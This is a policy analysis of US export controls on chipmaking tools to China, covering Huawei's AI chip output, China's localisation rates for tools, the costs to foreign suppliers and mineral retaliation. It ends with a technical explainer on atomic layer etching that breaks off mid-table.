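Part of the memory shortage comes from a lack of tools. The United States restricted sales of HBM in December 2024, but CXMT also lacks EUV and some of the equipment for converting ordinary memory lines to HBM. TrendForce's *2026 China AI Chip Industry* lists advanced packaging as a third severe constraint, alongside HBM and logic manufacturing.

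Epoch AI's breakdown of the gap between Huawei and Nvidia suggests that lithography will matter more as memory supply grows. In 2026 Nvidia has about 73 times as much usable HBM as Chinese makers can supply to Huawei, and 2.7 times as much computing power per gigabyte. By 2028 those ratios become 11 and 9. On a logarithmic scale, which suits factors that multiply, memory accounts for about 81% of the gap in 2026 and 52% in 2028. The rest comes from Huawei's weaker chips, which are due partly to lithography and partly to design. But Huawei would have trailed Nvidia even without controls, so the gap doesn't measure how many chips the controls have prevented.

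### China without further DUV purchases

A ban on new DUV scanners, as the MATCH Act proposes, would probably prevent few AI chips in the next few years. Patel and colleagues expect SMIC to have capacity for 80,000 advanced wafers a month in 2027. At 120 passes per wafer, that would take about 116 scanners running at half their rated speed, or a third of the estimated 340. The 5,000 wafers a month in the example would take about seven scanners.

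The calculation treats scanners as interchangeable, but many belong to memory makers or to fabs that make older chips, and some may not align successive patterns accurately enough for 7 nm. If Beijing gave AI chips priority, though, the shortage would mostly affect other products.

According to AEI, existing scanners also need specialised maintenance about every six months, which ASML often does at the customer's fab. McGuire thinks China probably couldn't keep its scanners running without ASML. If a fifth of the remaining scanners failed each year, a fleet of 340 would shrink to 174 in three years. Domestic replacements would help little at first. HotHardware's *China's New DUV Lithography Machines Mark A Major Shift* reports planned Chinese output of about five immersion scanners in 2026 and 20 in 2027, compared with the 131 that ASML shipped in 2025.

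AEI recommends restricting both sales and servicing. Its estimate of what the existing machines can produce is a stronger argument for restricting servicing than for restricting sales, at least for AI chips.

### Chips and parts from elsewhere

Most of Huawei's 2025 processors contained dies it had obtained from TSMC, so that year's output is poor evidence about the effect of controls on tools. Patel and colleagues put the number of these dies at more than 2.9 million, while CSIS puts it at 2 million. With two dies per processor and a 75% packaging yield, that is enough for about 1.1 million 910Cs by the first estimate and 750,000 by the second.

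The memory also came from abroad. Patel and colleagues estimate that China obtained 13 million HBM stacks, enough for 1.6 million 910Cs. Samsung supplied 11.4 million of them, including 7 million in the month between the announcement of the HBM controls and the date they took full effect.

Epoch AI estimates that in 2026, about 510,000 of the 1.5 million processors still depend on stockpiled or smuggled foreign HBM. The smuggled part is very uncertain. Epoch AI inferred it from unusually high revenue at two Samsung distributors, assuming a price of $15 per gigabyte.

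A study should therefore count separately the processors made entirely in China, those with foreign dies or memory, legal imports, and smuggled chips. Only the first count directly measures what Chinese fabs can do with the tools they have.

Changes in US chip policy affect the other accounts, and possibly domestic output too. McGuire considered what would happen if Nvidia sold China 3 million H200s in 2026. The sale would have given China more computing power than it could make domestically in a year until at least 2028, without any new chipmaking tools. In practice, Chinese companies waited months for permission to order any H200s, and then could order them only for specific institutions and uses, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60 percent*.

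A shortage of Nvidia chips also pushes Chinese customers towards Huawei. Restrictions on chips may therefore raise Chinese production, while restrictions on tools lower it. If Chinese customers bought Nvidia's H200s instead of Huawei's chips, Huawei's output could fall for reasons unrelated to its equipment.

### Fast growth from a low base

Sceptics can point to rapid growth. If the estimates by Patel and colleagues and by Epoch AI are right, Huawei's output will almost triple between 2024 and 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China’s AI chip crown in 2026* cites a Financial Times report that Huawei expects its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion to $12 billion in 2026. Two new Huawei fabs could eventually produce more than SMIC's comparable lines. China plans to raise its output of 7 nm and 5 nm wafers fivefold within two years, to 100,000 a month, according to Tom's Hardware's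 *China to increase leading-edge chip output by 5x in two years*.

Planned capacity may not turn into production, and estimates of current capacity differ. Patel and colleagues forecast 45,000 wafers a month at 7 nm and below by the end of 2025. UBS puts China's capacity at 30,000–50,000 wafers a month for everything at 28 nm and below, which would leave much less for 7 nm than Patel and colleagues forecast. Some of the growth in processors also came from stockpiles of foreign dies and memory that both Epoch AI and Patel and colleagues expected to run out in 2026.

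Defenders of the controls also reply that Nvidia is growing faster than Huawei. Even in his high case, McGuire expects Huawei's computing output to fall from 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 to 2% in 2027. In Epoch AI's model, Nvidia produces nearly 100 million H100-equivalents in 2028, while Huawei produces about 1 million using Chinese HBM. Huawei does somewhat better on memory bandwidth, where its share rises from 1.4% in 2026 to 3.2% in 2028.

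That reply is weaker if the aim is to keep China below a fixed level of computing power. In an optimistic scenario for Chinese memory production, Epoch AI estimates that Huawei could make 12–18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. That is 14–20 times its estimated output in 2026, but less than a fifth of what Nvidia might make in 2028.

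## Measuring China's replacement of foreign tools and the cost to suppliers

The main objection to controls on tools is that they could hold down China's chip output for some years but still fail in the end if they strengthen the Chinese toolmakers that will replace foreign ones. This objection also bears on an official aim of the controls, since the Bureau of Industry and Security has aimed since December 2024 to impair China's own equipment industry as well as its chipmaking.

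### Two accounts of the same growth

Reinsch, Whitney and Schleich, in *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls*, argue that broad American controls have "turbocharged" China's effort to stop using American tools. In their account, Chinese fabs come to see American suppliers as unreliable, so they set up production lines that don't need American machines and buy from Chinese toolmakers or companies in third countries. American toolmakers then lose revenue, spend less on research and may eventually lose their technical lead. Applied Materials and Onto Innovation, two American toolmakers with sales at stake, paid for the report, which is a reason to check the argument but doesn't refute it.

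The controls might do more than subsidies did to raise Chinese toolmakers' market share. According to CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, state support from 2014 onwards had little effect on that share through 2021 because fabs didn't want Chinese machines. The risk of losing foreign supply gave the fabs their own reason to buy them. Toolmakers may also use the controls to decide what to develop. In May 2025, the chairman of AMEC said his company would soon finish more than 20 types of deposition equipment that foreign governments restrict, according to ECNS's *China narrows semiconductor equipment gap* (2026).

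CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, written by Greg Allen and funded by RAND, argues that China's drive for self-reliance came before the US chip controls. It quotes a Chinese roadmap from September 2015 that set targets for the localisation rate, the share of China's spending on chipmaking tools that goes to Chinese suppliers. The targets were 50% for 90–32 nm tools by 2020 and 30% for 20–14 nm tools by 2025. The roadmap also called for Chinese immersion scanners by 2025 and EUV scanners by 2030. The United States began its current series of chip controls only in April 2018, with a ban on sales to the Chinese telecoms company ZTE. Allen adds that China came to dominate the machinery for making solar cells without export controls to provoke it.

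Allen also collected data on research spending by the eight largest listed Chinese toolmakers. It grew very fast both before and after the controls, though somewhat more slowly after 2021. He suggests that growth may have slowed because the 2022 and 2023 rules cut Chinese toolmakers off from American parts and advice, and because Chinese fabs were stockpiling foreign machines, which left less demand for domestic ones. He accepts that the data can't confirm either explanation. The data also leave out Huawei's equipment subsidiaries and include Naura's solar and battery business, which brings in about 18% of Naura's revenue.

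The roadmap proves that China had the goal before the controls, but the objection is that American policy sped up its pursuit. One of Allen's own examples supports that objection. In 2019, the Chinese memory maker YMTC and its suppliers put more than 800 people to work full time on removing American technology from its supply chain. No significant American control applied to YMTC at the time, and Allen says the company acted out of fear of future ones. American policy may therefore have sped up localisation even at companies not yet under significant controls. Allen concedes that the controls increased China's desire for its own tools, but replies that wanting them is not the same as being able to make them.

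### How much China buys from its own toolmakers

Every published estimate shows a steep rise, but they disagree about how far it has gone.

| Estimate | Earlier value | Later value | What it appears to measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yole Group | 8% in 2021 | 23.2% in 2025 | Spending on tools in China |
| Bernstein | Under 10% in 2021, 15% in 2023 | Over 25% in 2026 | Sales of tools in China |
| CSIS (Allen) | None | 9.6% in 2023 | Spending by all customers in China |
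| Ijiwei, by spending | None | 23% in 2025 | Chinese companies' spending on new tools |
| Ijiwei, by installation | 25% in 2024 | 35% in 2025 | Tools installed in fabs in China |

Yole Group's *China's semiconductor equipment localization enters a new growth phase* has the longest series of localization rates and forecasts 39% by 2030. Yole Group's *Mainland China Semiconductor Equipment Industry 2026* puts China's total market at $30.0 billion in 2021 and $46.7 billion in 2025. If the rates and the totals cover the same goods, Chinese suppliers' sales rose from $2.4 billion to $10.8 billion over that period, or about 46% a year, and foreign suppliers lost market share even though their sales rose from $27.6 billion to $35.9 billion.

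The estimates differ partly because they cover different buyers. Allen's 9.6% includes foreign companies' fabs in China, whereas Ijiwei's 23% is described as a share of what Chinese companies spend. Suppose Chinese companies' fabs spend $40 billion, 23% of it on Chinese tools, and foreign-owned fabs in China spend $7 billion, none of it on Chinese tools. Chinese tools would then make up under 20% of spending in the country as a whole.

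Ijiwei's 35% is harder to interpret. It has been described as a share of the machines already in the fabs, up from 25% a year earlier, but that share can't easily rise so fast. If the fabs had 100 machines, 25 of them Chinese, they would have to add, for example, 40 in a year, 24 of them Chinese, to reach 35%. The wording in Wang (2026), *Chinese chip tools reach 35% of equipment installed at local fabs*, also fits a share of the tools installed during 2025, which is more plausible.

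CSIS's article on the localisation drive compares a pre-control share of 10–15% with the 35%, and describes both as shares of the market. If the older figure measures spending, as most such estimates do, the comparison exaggerates the rise, because the 2025 share of spending is about 23%. The article also says that China has exceeded its 30% target for 2025, but in the 2015 roadmap that target applied only to tools for 20–14 nm processes.

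Stockpiling distorts the rate even when everyone agrees on the definition. Suppose Chinese toolmakers sell $5 billion a year in a $35 billion market, a rate of 14%. If fabs import $10 billion of tools a year early, the rate falls to 11% that year and rises to 20% the next, although Chinese sales haven't changed. A study should therefore track Chinese suppliers' sales as well as their share, and average both over several years.

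### Market shares by type of tool

CSET's figures are shares of the world market, so they look much lower than Yole's. Since Chinese toolmakers sell mostly at home, a rough conversion is possible:

share of China's purchases ≈ share of world sales ÷ China's share of world purchases

Silverado (2026), a policy research group, puts China's share of the world market in 2025 at about 37%. The table applies that share to the 2025 update of CSET's data in *Inside Beijing's Chipmaking Offensive, One Year On* (Dohmen and Feldgoise, 2026).

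| Tool type | China's world share, change 2019–24 | World share in 2025 | Implied share in China | Yole's share in China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planarisation (polishing the wafer flat) | +8 points | 12.6% | 34% | Over 30% |
| Etching and cleaning | +6 points | 10.2% | 28% | Over 30% |
| Deposition | +6 points | 9.8% | 26% | Over 30% |
| Ion implantation | Fell | Up 2.8 points | Not available | About 12% |
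| Lithography | About zero | 0.2% | 0.5% | Under 5% |
| Testing | +5 points | Fell | Not available | Not available |
| Advanced packaging | +4 points | Fell | Not available | Not available |

The two sources roughly agree once their figures use the same denominator. The remaining differences are unsurprising because China's share of world purchases varies by type of tool, and Yole groups wafer-thinning machines with planarisation tools. TrendForce, citing the Taiwanese outlet Anue, gives higher domestic shares than Yole, at 25% rather than 12% for measurement tools and 18% rather than under 5% for lithography. Anue's figures come without a stated denominator, so readers can't tell whether it counts machines, includes simpler equipment or is wrong.

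China's market share varies widely within the broad tool categories. According to CSET, Chinese companies had 11% of the world market for dry etching tools in 2024, compared with 59% for US companies and 29% for Japanese ones. They had 10% of the market for physical vapour deposition tools, up from 1% in 2019, and Naura accounted for almost all of it. But they had less than 1% of the market for atomic layer deposition, which builds films one layer of atoms at a time and matters most for advanced chips. Their share was 69% for testers of simple analogue and single-function chips.

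A change of ownership can also shift a country's market share without any change in technology. China and Japan each hold 35% of the market for dry stripping tools, which use gas to remove leftover photoresist. Much of China's share comes from Mattson Technology, a US-based company that a Beijing state investor bought in 2016.

### Why sales lag behind capability

A new etching or deposition tool typically needs 18–24 months on an advanced production line before the fab approves it for regular use, according to Tom's Hardware's *SMIC founder and AMEC CEO urge Chinese fabs*. The fab checks that the tool stays clean, fast and consistent over months of continuous work, and large orders come only after approval. The share of Chinese tools measured in 2025 therefore partly reflects what those tools could do in 2022 or 2023, and a study that ends a year after a new rule will miss most of any acceleration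 in replacement.

Sales data would also exclude machines that Huawei's fabs get from Huawei's own subsidiaries. American Affairs (2026) describes a Huawei-led network of thousands of affiliated companies working alongside the traditional toolmakers, so China's capability may be rising without appearing in market data.

Sales can also overstate capability, because most Chinese tools are sold for older processes. Chinese suppliers have 50–60% of etching at mature nodes and over 80% of photoresist stripping, according to Ijiwei figures in the Tom's Hardware article. TrendForce's *China Semicon Equipment* (2026) reports early Chinese tools capable of 7 nm work, but says toolmakers still lack the close exchange with fabs needed to qualify at advanced nodes. The best measure of capability would be the share of steps in a named advanced process for which a fab has approved a Chinese machine. Few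 fabs publish this, so researchers would have to interview engineers or use tender records.

### A test that could separate the two accounts

Foreign governments restricted exports of different types of tools at different times. If controls speed up Chinese toolmakers, their sales of each type should grow faster after governments restrict it. If China's drive for self-reliance would have produced the same growth without controls, sales of restricted and unrestricted types should change in the same way. The growth rates in this example are invented.

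| Yearly growth in Chinese suppliers' sales | 2014–18 | 2019–22 | 2023–25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools controlled from 2019 | 20% | 35% | 35% |
| Tools controlled from 2023 | 22% | 30% | 37% |
| Tools never controlled | 25% | 33% | 33% |

Growth in the uncontrolled types rises by 8 points in 2019, and growth in the types controlled that year rises by 15, so the control seems to have added 7 points. The types controlled from 2023 match the uncontrolled types until that year, then also gain 7 points. This repetition would be good evidence for the objection, because a one-off subsidy in 2019 could not easily produce both gains.

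With real data, the researcher would estimate

log(sales) = type effect + year effect + the type's own trend before 2019 + β × controlled

where sales are those of Chinese suppliers in China and β is positive if controls speed them up. The older trend is essential. If Chinese sales of a tool were already growing by 35% a year in 2016, growth of 35% in 2023 says nothing for the objection. CSET's comparison starts in 2019, so a study would need older market data or the accounts of Chinese toolmakers from about 2014.

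The example doesn't explain the 8 points of extra growth that all types share from 2019. That growth could come from Chinese subsidies, or from fabs like YMTC that feared they would be next. Comparing types of tool can't separate these causes, because fear of American policy affects the uncontrolled types as well. Monthly tender records might help. Fear is the more likely cause if Chinese toolmakers began winning more tenders soon after the ZTE ban of April 2018 or the Huawei listing of May 2019, and subsidies are more likely if the change followed new state funding. A worldwide shortage of tools, which 이 names as another reason for recent Chinese purchases, should most affect the tools with the longest delivery times.

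Controls also both help and hurt Chinese toolmakers. A ban on foreign machines gives them customers, while a ban on parts and expert help makes their machines harder to build. A single β captures only the net effect. Researchers can separate the two effects by recording each kind of ban as its own variable and by comparing toolmakers that relied heavily on American parts before the rules with those that didn't.

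### Governments control the tools that China makes worst

CSET's figures are weak evidence that the controls work. China has gained almost nothing in lithography, where foreign restrictions are oldest and tightest, and a great deal in simple test equipment. But governments chose to restrict lithography because China couldn't make advanced scanners, so its progress there would probably have been slow even without controls.

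This selection biases a simple comparison against the objection. Suppose that without controls, Chinese toolmakers' sales of an easy tool would grow by 40% a year and their sales of a difficult one by 10%. If a control on the difficult tool raises its sales growth to 20%, the control has doubled the pace of Chinese progress on that tool, yet its sales still grow only half as fast as those of the easy tool.

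Measuring growth in China's share in percentage points can give the opposite result from measuring it as a ratio. Suppose its share of a difficult tool rises from 1% to 3%, while its share of an easy one rises from 10% to 16%. The difficult tool gained only 2 points compared with 6 for the easy one, but its share tripled while the easy tool's grew by 60%. Defenders of the controls could cite the smaller point gain, and critics could cite the tripling. A study should therefore choose its main scale in advance and report both.

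Comparing each type of tool with its own earlier trend removes part of the bias. Comparing tools controlled early with tools controlled late also helps, since officials eventually judged both to be chokepoints. The closest comparison is between machines just above and just below a technical threshold, such as two deposition tools when the rule covers only one. But the same Chinese engineers may work on both, so a control on one could speed up work on the other or take staff away from it.

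There are also only about a dozen broad types of tool, so a jump by one company can dominate a category. China's share of planarisation went from 1.5% in 2022 to almost 11% in 2023, nearly all of it through one company, Hwatsing. Researchers should repeat the estimate, leaving out one category at a time, to check whether the result depends on any single one.

Nobody seems to have published this test. The evidence so far suggests that the controls sped up Chinese fabs' purchases of Chinese tools, at least for older nodes. The localisation rate was still about 8% six years after the 2015 roadmap, then nearly tripled in the next four years. People in the Chinese industry also credit the restrictions with speeding up its growth, according to Yicai Global's *China's Chipmaking Equipment Industry Faces Shake-Out After Players Multiply, Insiders Say*. There is much less evidence of faster progress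 on the tools that are hardest to make. It is unknown how much of the increase would have happened without the controls, so it is also unknown how much of the foreign toolmakers' loss the controls caused.

### Sales lost to rivals

If Chinese suppliers had still held only 8% of China's market in 2025, which Yole puts at $46.7 billion, foreign companies would have sold $43.0 billion there, about $7.1 billion more than they did. That difference is the cost to foreign suppliers of all localisation since 2021, including any that would have happened without the controls. If the Chinese share would have reached 15% without the controls, they account for $3.8 billion of the lost sales. Neither figure includes machines that the controls stopped China from buying, because Yole's market total excludes them.

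American toolmakers told CSIS that their sales in China were growing, but much more slowly than they would have if customers had not switched to other suppliers. This is plausible, though companies that oppose the controls have an interest in giving a high estimate of lost sales. Their published revenue has not collapsed. Allen found that the three largest American toolmakers' sales grew faster in China than in the rest of the world every year from 2016 to 2024, though the 2024 figure is an estimate. He attributes this to fabs buying early, which may reduce sales in later years.

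To measure the loss, a researcher can sort the orders that an American supplier would have expected into four groups:

expected orders = orders kept + orders lost to Chinese rivals + orders lost to third-country rivals + machines never bought

Tender records that name the winner can supply the second and third terms for individual fabs. Separating the two matters for policy because closer cooperation with Tokyo could stop the loss of orders to Japan but not to Naura.

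Japanese toolmakers seem to be losing ground in China too. The five largest companies' combined sales to China fell by 10% in the year to March 2026, the first fall on record, according to TrendForce's *Top Five Japanese Chip Toolmakers Reportedly See 10% China Sales Drop* (2026). TrendForce links the fall to China's progress in making its own tools, though Japan's export controls and the end of stockpiling could also have contributed. Tokyo Electron expected China's share of its revenue to drop from over 40% to about 35% in the following year, Tom's Hardware reports.

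Suppliers recover some of their lost Chinese sales in other countries. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, told analysts in 2024 that the company bases its sales forecasts on world demand for wafers, and that it doesn't matter which country processes them. If a customer orders advanced chips from Taiwan because SMIC can't make them, suppliers sell the tools to Taiwan instead. A study that counts only lost Chinese revenue will therefore overstate the cost to suppliers.

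The controls may hurt American workers even where the companies avoid harm. Allen divided the three American companies' tool sales in China by US exports of such tools to China. The ratio rose from 1.1 in 2016 to 1.5 in 2020, then from 1.6 in 2021 to 3.1 in 2024, as the companies supplied more of the Chinese market from factories abroad. Industry sources told him that much of this change began as a legal way around rules that applied only to exports from the United States.

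Chinese toolmakers are not earning much from their gains in market share. Hsiao (2026) reports in *China's chip-tool makers are winning share and paying for it in margins* that nine of ten listed toolmakers raised their revenue by between 13.9% and 49.1% in the first half of 2026, but most gross margins did not rise. Dozens of companies now sell very similar machines and compete on price. This weakens the last step of the objection, in which Chinese toolmakers use their new revenue to overtake foreign ones, although state funding can replace profit for some time.

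### Research spending

According to the objection, lost sales will reduce research in the long term. If toolmakers spend 15% of revenue on research, an illustrative figure, a $7.1 billion loss in sales would cut research spending by about $1.1 billion a year across all foreign suppliers.

CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?*, by Andreas Schumacher, examined the 30 companies in the Philadelphia Semiconductor Index, a share index that includes chip designers as well as toolmakers. Schumacher read transcripts of their investor calls and sorted the companies by whether they said the 2019 Huawei listing or the October 2022 controls had affected them. He then compared research spending in the two years before and the two years after each measure.

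| Measure | Affected companies | Unaffected companies |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei listing, research spending | About +30% | About +30% |
| Huawei listing, patent filings | +21% | +12% |
| October 2022 controls, research spending | +68% | +27% |

Schumacher found no sign of harm, and no company told investors that the 2019 listing had reduced its innovation. He doesn't claim that the controls caused the faster growth after 2022. The affected companies were the ones selling to AI data centres, where demand was booming, and government subsidies arrived in the same period.

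The comparison also doesn't include the earlier trend in each group's research spending. If a company's spending grows by 30% every year, its total over two years is 69% higher than over the previous two, with or without a new rule. Steady growth of about 13% a year gives an increase of 27%. The 2022 result could therefore have occurred if both groups' spending had kept growing at its earlier rate.

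Schumacher chose the 30 companies that were in the index in September 2024, almost at the end of the period, so a company that had shrunk enough to leave it would be missing. He also weighted all companies equally and combined toolmakers with designers, whose losses from the controls differ in kind. The study is good evidence against a sudden collapse in research, but it can't rule out that toolmakers would have spent more without the controls. Two years is also too short to test a claim about long-term leadership.

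A better design would study only toolmakers and compare research spending in product lines that depended heavily on restricted Chinese customers with spending in lines that didn't. Companies seldom publish research budgets by product, so this would probably need confidential data that a government can demand.

### Retaliation through minerals

China has responded to controls on chips and tools by restricting exports of minerals whose supply it dominates. In August 2023, weeks after the Netherlands published its rule on DUV scanners, China began requiring export licences for gallium and germanium, two metals used in specialised chips and optics. On 3 December 2024, the day after the large American rule, it banned exports of both metals and of antimony to the United States. In October 2025, soon after the Affiliates Rule, it announced much wider controls on rare earths, a group of metals used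 in magnets, motors and some chipmaking tools. China suspended the ban and the October measures in November 2025, when the United States suspended the Affiliates Rule.

The direct cost to a buyer is

cost = extra price × quantity bought + value of production lost to shortages

Lost production can cost a company far more than higher prices. A company that uses 10 tonnes of gallium a year and pays an extra $500 a kilogram loses $5 million, but if it runs out, it may have to stop making products worth many times that. Researchers can estimate the extra price from how much the gap between prices inside and outside China has grown since the restriction, but they need company surveys to estimate lost production.

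It is harder to determine how much of the cost of China's mineral controls is due to the tool controls. China also used mineral controls in its tariff dispute with the United States, notably in April 2025, so attributing the whole cost to the tool controls would overstate their effect. Timing helps identify the cause when a Chinese measure follows a chip rule by a day, but it helps much less when tariffs and chip rules change in the same month.

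Retaliation can also lead a government to give up some of its own controls. Washington suspended the Affiliates Rule in talks where China used its hold on minerals as a bargaining chip. Trade data and company accounts won't show that loss. A study that compares the benefits and drawbacks of a new control should include the chance that the government will have to suspend it.

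## How atomic layer etching works and which chips need it

Whether atomic layer etching (ALE) tools should be export-controlled depends first on what they can do that ordinary etching tools can't. Most of the published evidence comes from companies that sell the tools, especially Lam Research, so it is more reliable about how the process works than about how much fabs need it.

### Where ordinary plasma etching falls short

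An ordinary etching tool feeds all its gases into the chamber together and keeps the plasma running until the film is gone. The plasma supplies uncharged reactive fragments called radicals, which drift to the surface and react with it, and charged particles called ions, which accelerate straight down and knock the reacted material loose. Together they etch quickly, at 10 to 10,000 nm a minute according to EMD Electronics (2024), a supplier of chipmaking materials.

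Ions fly in a straight line and reach the bottom of a narrow trench about as easily as that of a wide one, but radicals bounce off the walls and many never arrive. Huard, Zhang and colleagues (2017) explain in *Atomic layer etching of 3D structures in silicon* that this makes both the mix of particles at the bottom and the etching speed vary with the shape of the opening.

The damage from uneven etch depth depends on selectivity, the ratio between how fast the plasma removes the target film and how fast it removes the material underneath. Suppose the plasma cuts through a 50 nm film in wide trenches in the time it cuts 40 nm in narrow ones. Finishing the narrow trenches takes 25% longer, enough time to remove another 12.5 nm of film in the wide ones if any were left. If the plasma etches the layer beneath at a tenth of that rate, the layer loses 1.25 nm where the wide trenches expose it.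 A 20 nm layer would easily survive this, but a 3 nm layer would lose over 40% of its thickness.

In *An Industry Perspective on Atomic Layer Etching* (Suri, Carver and colleagues, 2015), Intel engineers cited thinner films as a reason for interest in ALE. They also cited damage to the sidewalls of etched features, which matters more as the features get closer together.

Adjusting the plasma to fix one problem tends to make another worse. For example, faster ions may clear a trench more completely, but they also do more damage to the layer below. The conference abstract *Atomic Layer Etching of Silicon to Solve ARDE-Selectivity-Profile-Uniformity Trade-Offs* attributes this to radicals and ions that help meet one requirement but make another harder to meet.

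### One cycle on silicon

ALE separates the two jobs in time. On silicon, the usual cycle has four steps:

1. The tool lets in chlorine and lights a plasma, which splits the chlorine molecules into atoms. These bond to the silicon at the surface and weaken its hold on the silicon below. Once the surface is full, the reaction stops.
2. The tool pumps out the leftover chlorine.
3. The tool lets in argon and lights a second plasma. Argon ions strike the wafer with just enough energy to remove the chlorinated silicon. When that layer is gone, removal almost stops, because the bare silicon underneath holds together too strongly.
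4. The tool pumps out the argon and the waste, and the cycle starts again.

Because each reaction stops by itself, a narrow trench that receives chlorine slowly still becomes fully covered with it if the tool waits long enough. The wide trench next to it is covered sooner and then stops reacting. The number of cycles sets the depth, so small differences in plasma density across the wafer matter much less.

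In *Moving atomic layer etch from lab to fab*, Kanarik, Tan and colleagues at Lam Research compared atomic layer etching (ALE) with continuous etching. They removed about 50 nm of silicon, or 400 atomic layers, by each method under comparable conditions. Continuous etching added 15 atomic layers of roughness, while ALE added one. In trenches, continuous etching dug deeper at the corners, where ions bounce off the walls, while ALE left a flat floor.

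Despite its name, atomic layer etching (ALE) can remove more than one atomic layer per cycle. Huard and colleagues cite silicon experiments that removed 0.13 to 1.4 nm per cycle, or one to about eleven atomic layers. The essential feature is that each step stops on its own. *Thermal atomic layer etching* (Fischer, Routzahn and colleagues, 2021) reports that an industry workshop in April 2014 defined ALE as an etching process with at least two self-limited steps.

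### The ion-energy window

The argon step works only within a range of ion energies. Below the range, the ions leave chlorinated silicon behind. Above it, they start to knock out bare silicon, and the etching no longer stops on its own. In their computer model, Huard and colleagues put the range for silicon at 10 to 50 electronvolts (eV). One electronvolt is the energy an ion gains by crossing one volt.

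An etching tool sets the energy mainly through a voltage on the wafer:

ion energy ≈ plasma voltage + wafer voltage

The plasma itself typically contributes 20–30 eV of ion energy, according to *First Plasma Atomic Layer Etching of Diamond via O2/Kr Chemistry* (2026). That is above the lower edge of the energy window for silicon, so ions in the chlorine plasma can remove a little material before the argon step begins. For diamond, the window ran only from 37 to 38.5 eV, so an error of one volt could push the process out of it.

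Real cycles therefore fall short of the ideal. Huard and colleagues found that when some continuous etching occurs during a cycle, roughness returns, and sometimes uneven depth as well. Leftover chlorine causes both problems because it allows the argon plasma to etch continuously. In *Near Surface Damage and Mixing in Si-Cl2-Ar Atomic Layer Etching Processes*, Vella and Graves (2023) simulated individual atoms and found that argon ions also damage the silicon, leaving a disordered mixture at the top, whereas most diagrams show each layer coming off cleanly.

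### Thermal ALE

In the chlorine and argon cycle, the ions arrive from above, so the etch cuts downwards and removes little material from vertical walls. Thermal ALE uses gases and heat instead of ion bombardment, and removes material equally in all directions.

The best-studied thermal process etches aluminium oxide. Hydrogen fluoride gas first converts the surface into aluminium fluoride, which stays in place. A second gas, a tin compound, then swaps parts of its molecule for the fluorine. The products evaporate and expose fresh oxide. Fischer and colleagues explain that most thermal processes keep the wafer at one temperature, because a tool can heat a wafer quickly but can't cool it as quickly. Both reactions must therefore work at that temperature, and for many materials nobody has found a suitable pair of gases.

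Thermal ALE can reach surfaces that ions can't, such as the underside of an overhang or the side of a deep hole, but it can't cut a narrow vertical trench. It is also less mature than directional ALE. AtomicLimits' *Atomic Layer Etch Carves the Path to More Efficient Computing* (2022) says that directional ALE took almost 30 years to get from early research to mass production, and that chipmakers were only beginning to invest in making thermal ALE reliable and cheap enough to try.

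### The synergy measure

Engineers judge a directional process partly by its synergy, which is the share of the removal that happens only because the two steps work together:

S = (EPC − (α + β)) ÷ EPC

EPC is the depth removed per cycle, and α and β are the depths engineers measure when they run the first and second steps separately. Lam Research's patent *Designer atomic layer etching* gives an EPC of 0.70 nm, an α of 0.03 nm and a β of 0.04 nm for silicon. The synergy is (0.70 − 0.07) ÷ 0.70, or 90%. The patent also lists values for five other materials, all with argon ions in the second step.

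| Material | First step | Ion energy | EPC | α | β | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amorphous carbon | Oxygen plasma | 50 eV | 0.31 nm | 0 | 0.01 nm | 97% |
| Tungsten | Chlorine plasma | 60 eV | 0.21 nm | 0 | 0.01 nm | 95% |
| Gallium nitride | Chlorine plasma | 70 eV | 0.33 nm | 0 | 0.03 nm | 91% |
| Silicon | Chlorine plasma | 50 eV | 0.70 nm | 0.03 nm | 0.04 nm | 90% |
| Silicon dioxide | Chlorine plasma | 70 eV | 0.50 nm | 0 | 0.10 nm | 80% |
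| Germanium | Chlorine plasma | 25 eV | 0.80 nm | 0.20 nm | 0.07 nm | 66% |

In the patent, synergy above about 90% is high and synergy below about 60% is low. Kanarik, Tan and colleagues reported in 2017 that, across the same six materials, synergy rises with the energy that binds a material's atoms together. Germanium's atoms are loosely bound, so it etches too readily during the chlorine step.

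The results also depend on the gases used. *Atomic layer etching of SiO2 using sequential SF6 gas and Ar plasma* (2024) reports 100% synergy for silicon dioxide, with sulfur hexafluoride gas in place of the chlorine plasma. Diamond's atoms are very tightly bound, but its energy window is tiny because oxygen weakens its surface only slightly.

High synergy doesn't prove that a process stops by itself. If a tool purges badly, chlorine lingers into the argon step and the wafer etches continuously until the chlorine is gone, which increases the depth etched per cycle. Neither step removes much alone, so the synergy is still high. Engineers should also double the length of each step and check that the depth per cycle hardly changes.

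### The cost in time

At 0.70 nm a cycle, removing 50 nm of silicon takes 72 cycles, or 12 minutes if each cycle lasts 10 seconds. Continuous etching at 100 nm a minute, a modest speed in EMD's range, would take 30 seconds.

A chamber that spends 12 minutes on each wafer can process five an hour. A fab would need four such chambers for this step to match the machine in the earlier capacity example, which handled 20 wafers an hour, not counting the time to move wafers in and out.

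Early silicon processes took one to five minutes per cycle, rather than 10 seconds, and removed 0.01–0.1 nm a minute, so etching 50 nm would have taken at least eight hours. Without a plasma, chlorine molecules needed about 30 seconds to saturate the surface, and some laboratories used separate ion-beam equipment for the removal step. Kanarik and colleagues sped up both steps by using a plasma for each and switching gases quickly. *Atomic Layer Etching* (2018) credits plasma with making the technique a thousand times faster than earlier approaches.

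Fabs can save time by using ALE, which is slower but gentler than continuous etching, only at the end, when the plasma is about to reach the layer underneath. If continuous etching removes the first 45 nm in 27 seconds and eight ALE cycles remove the rest, the step takes under two minutes.

Low speed still limits the use of atomic layer etching (ALE). Semiconductor Engineering's *Atomic Layer Etch Expands to New Markets* reports that ALE entered production for a few uses around 2016 but did not spread widely because it was slow. AIP's *Atomic layer etching brings 'cutting-edge' method to semiconductor nanofabrication* (2026) summarises an industry paper in which Lee, Ra and Bai still name low throughput and complexity as barriers, though they expect to overcome them soon.

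### Which chips need it

ALE is required for a use if no other method can do the job at an acceptable yield, preferred if another method works but gives worse results, and replaceable if the difference is small. Chipmakers rarely publish yields with and without ALE, so these ratings are judgements.

| Use | Rating | Main alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Spacers in multi-patterning | Replaceable at coarser spacings, preferred at the finest | Pulsed or cyclic plasma etching |
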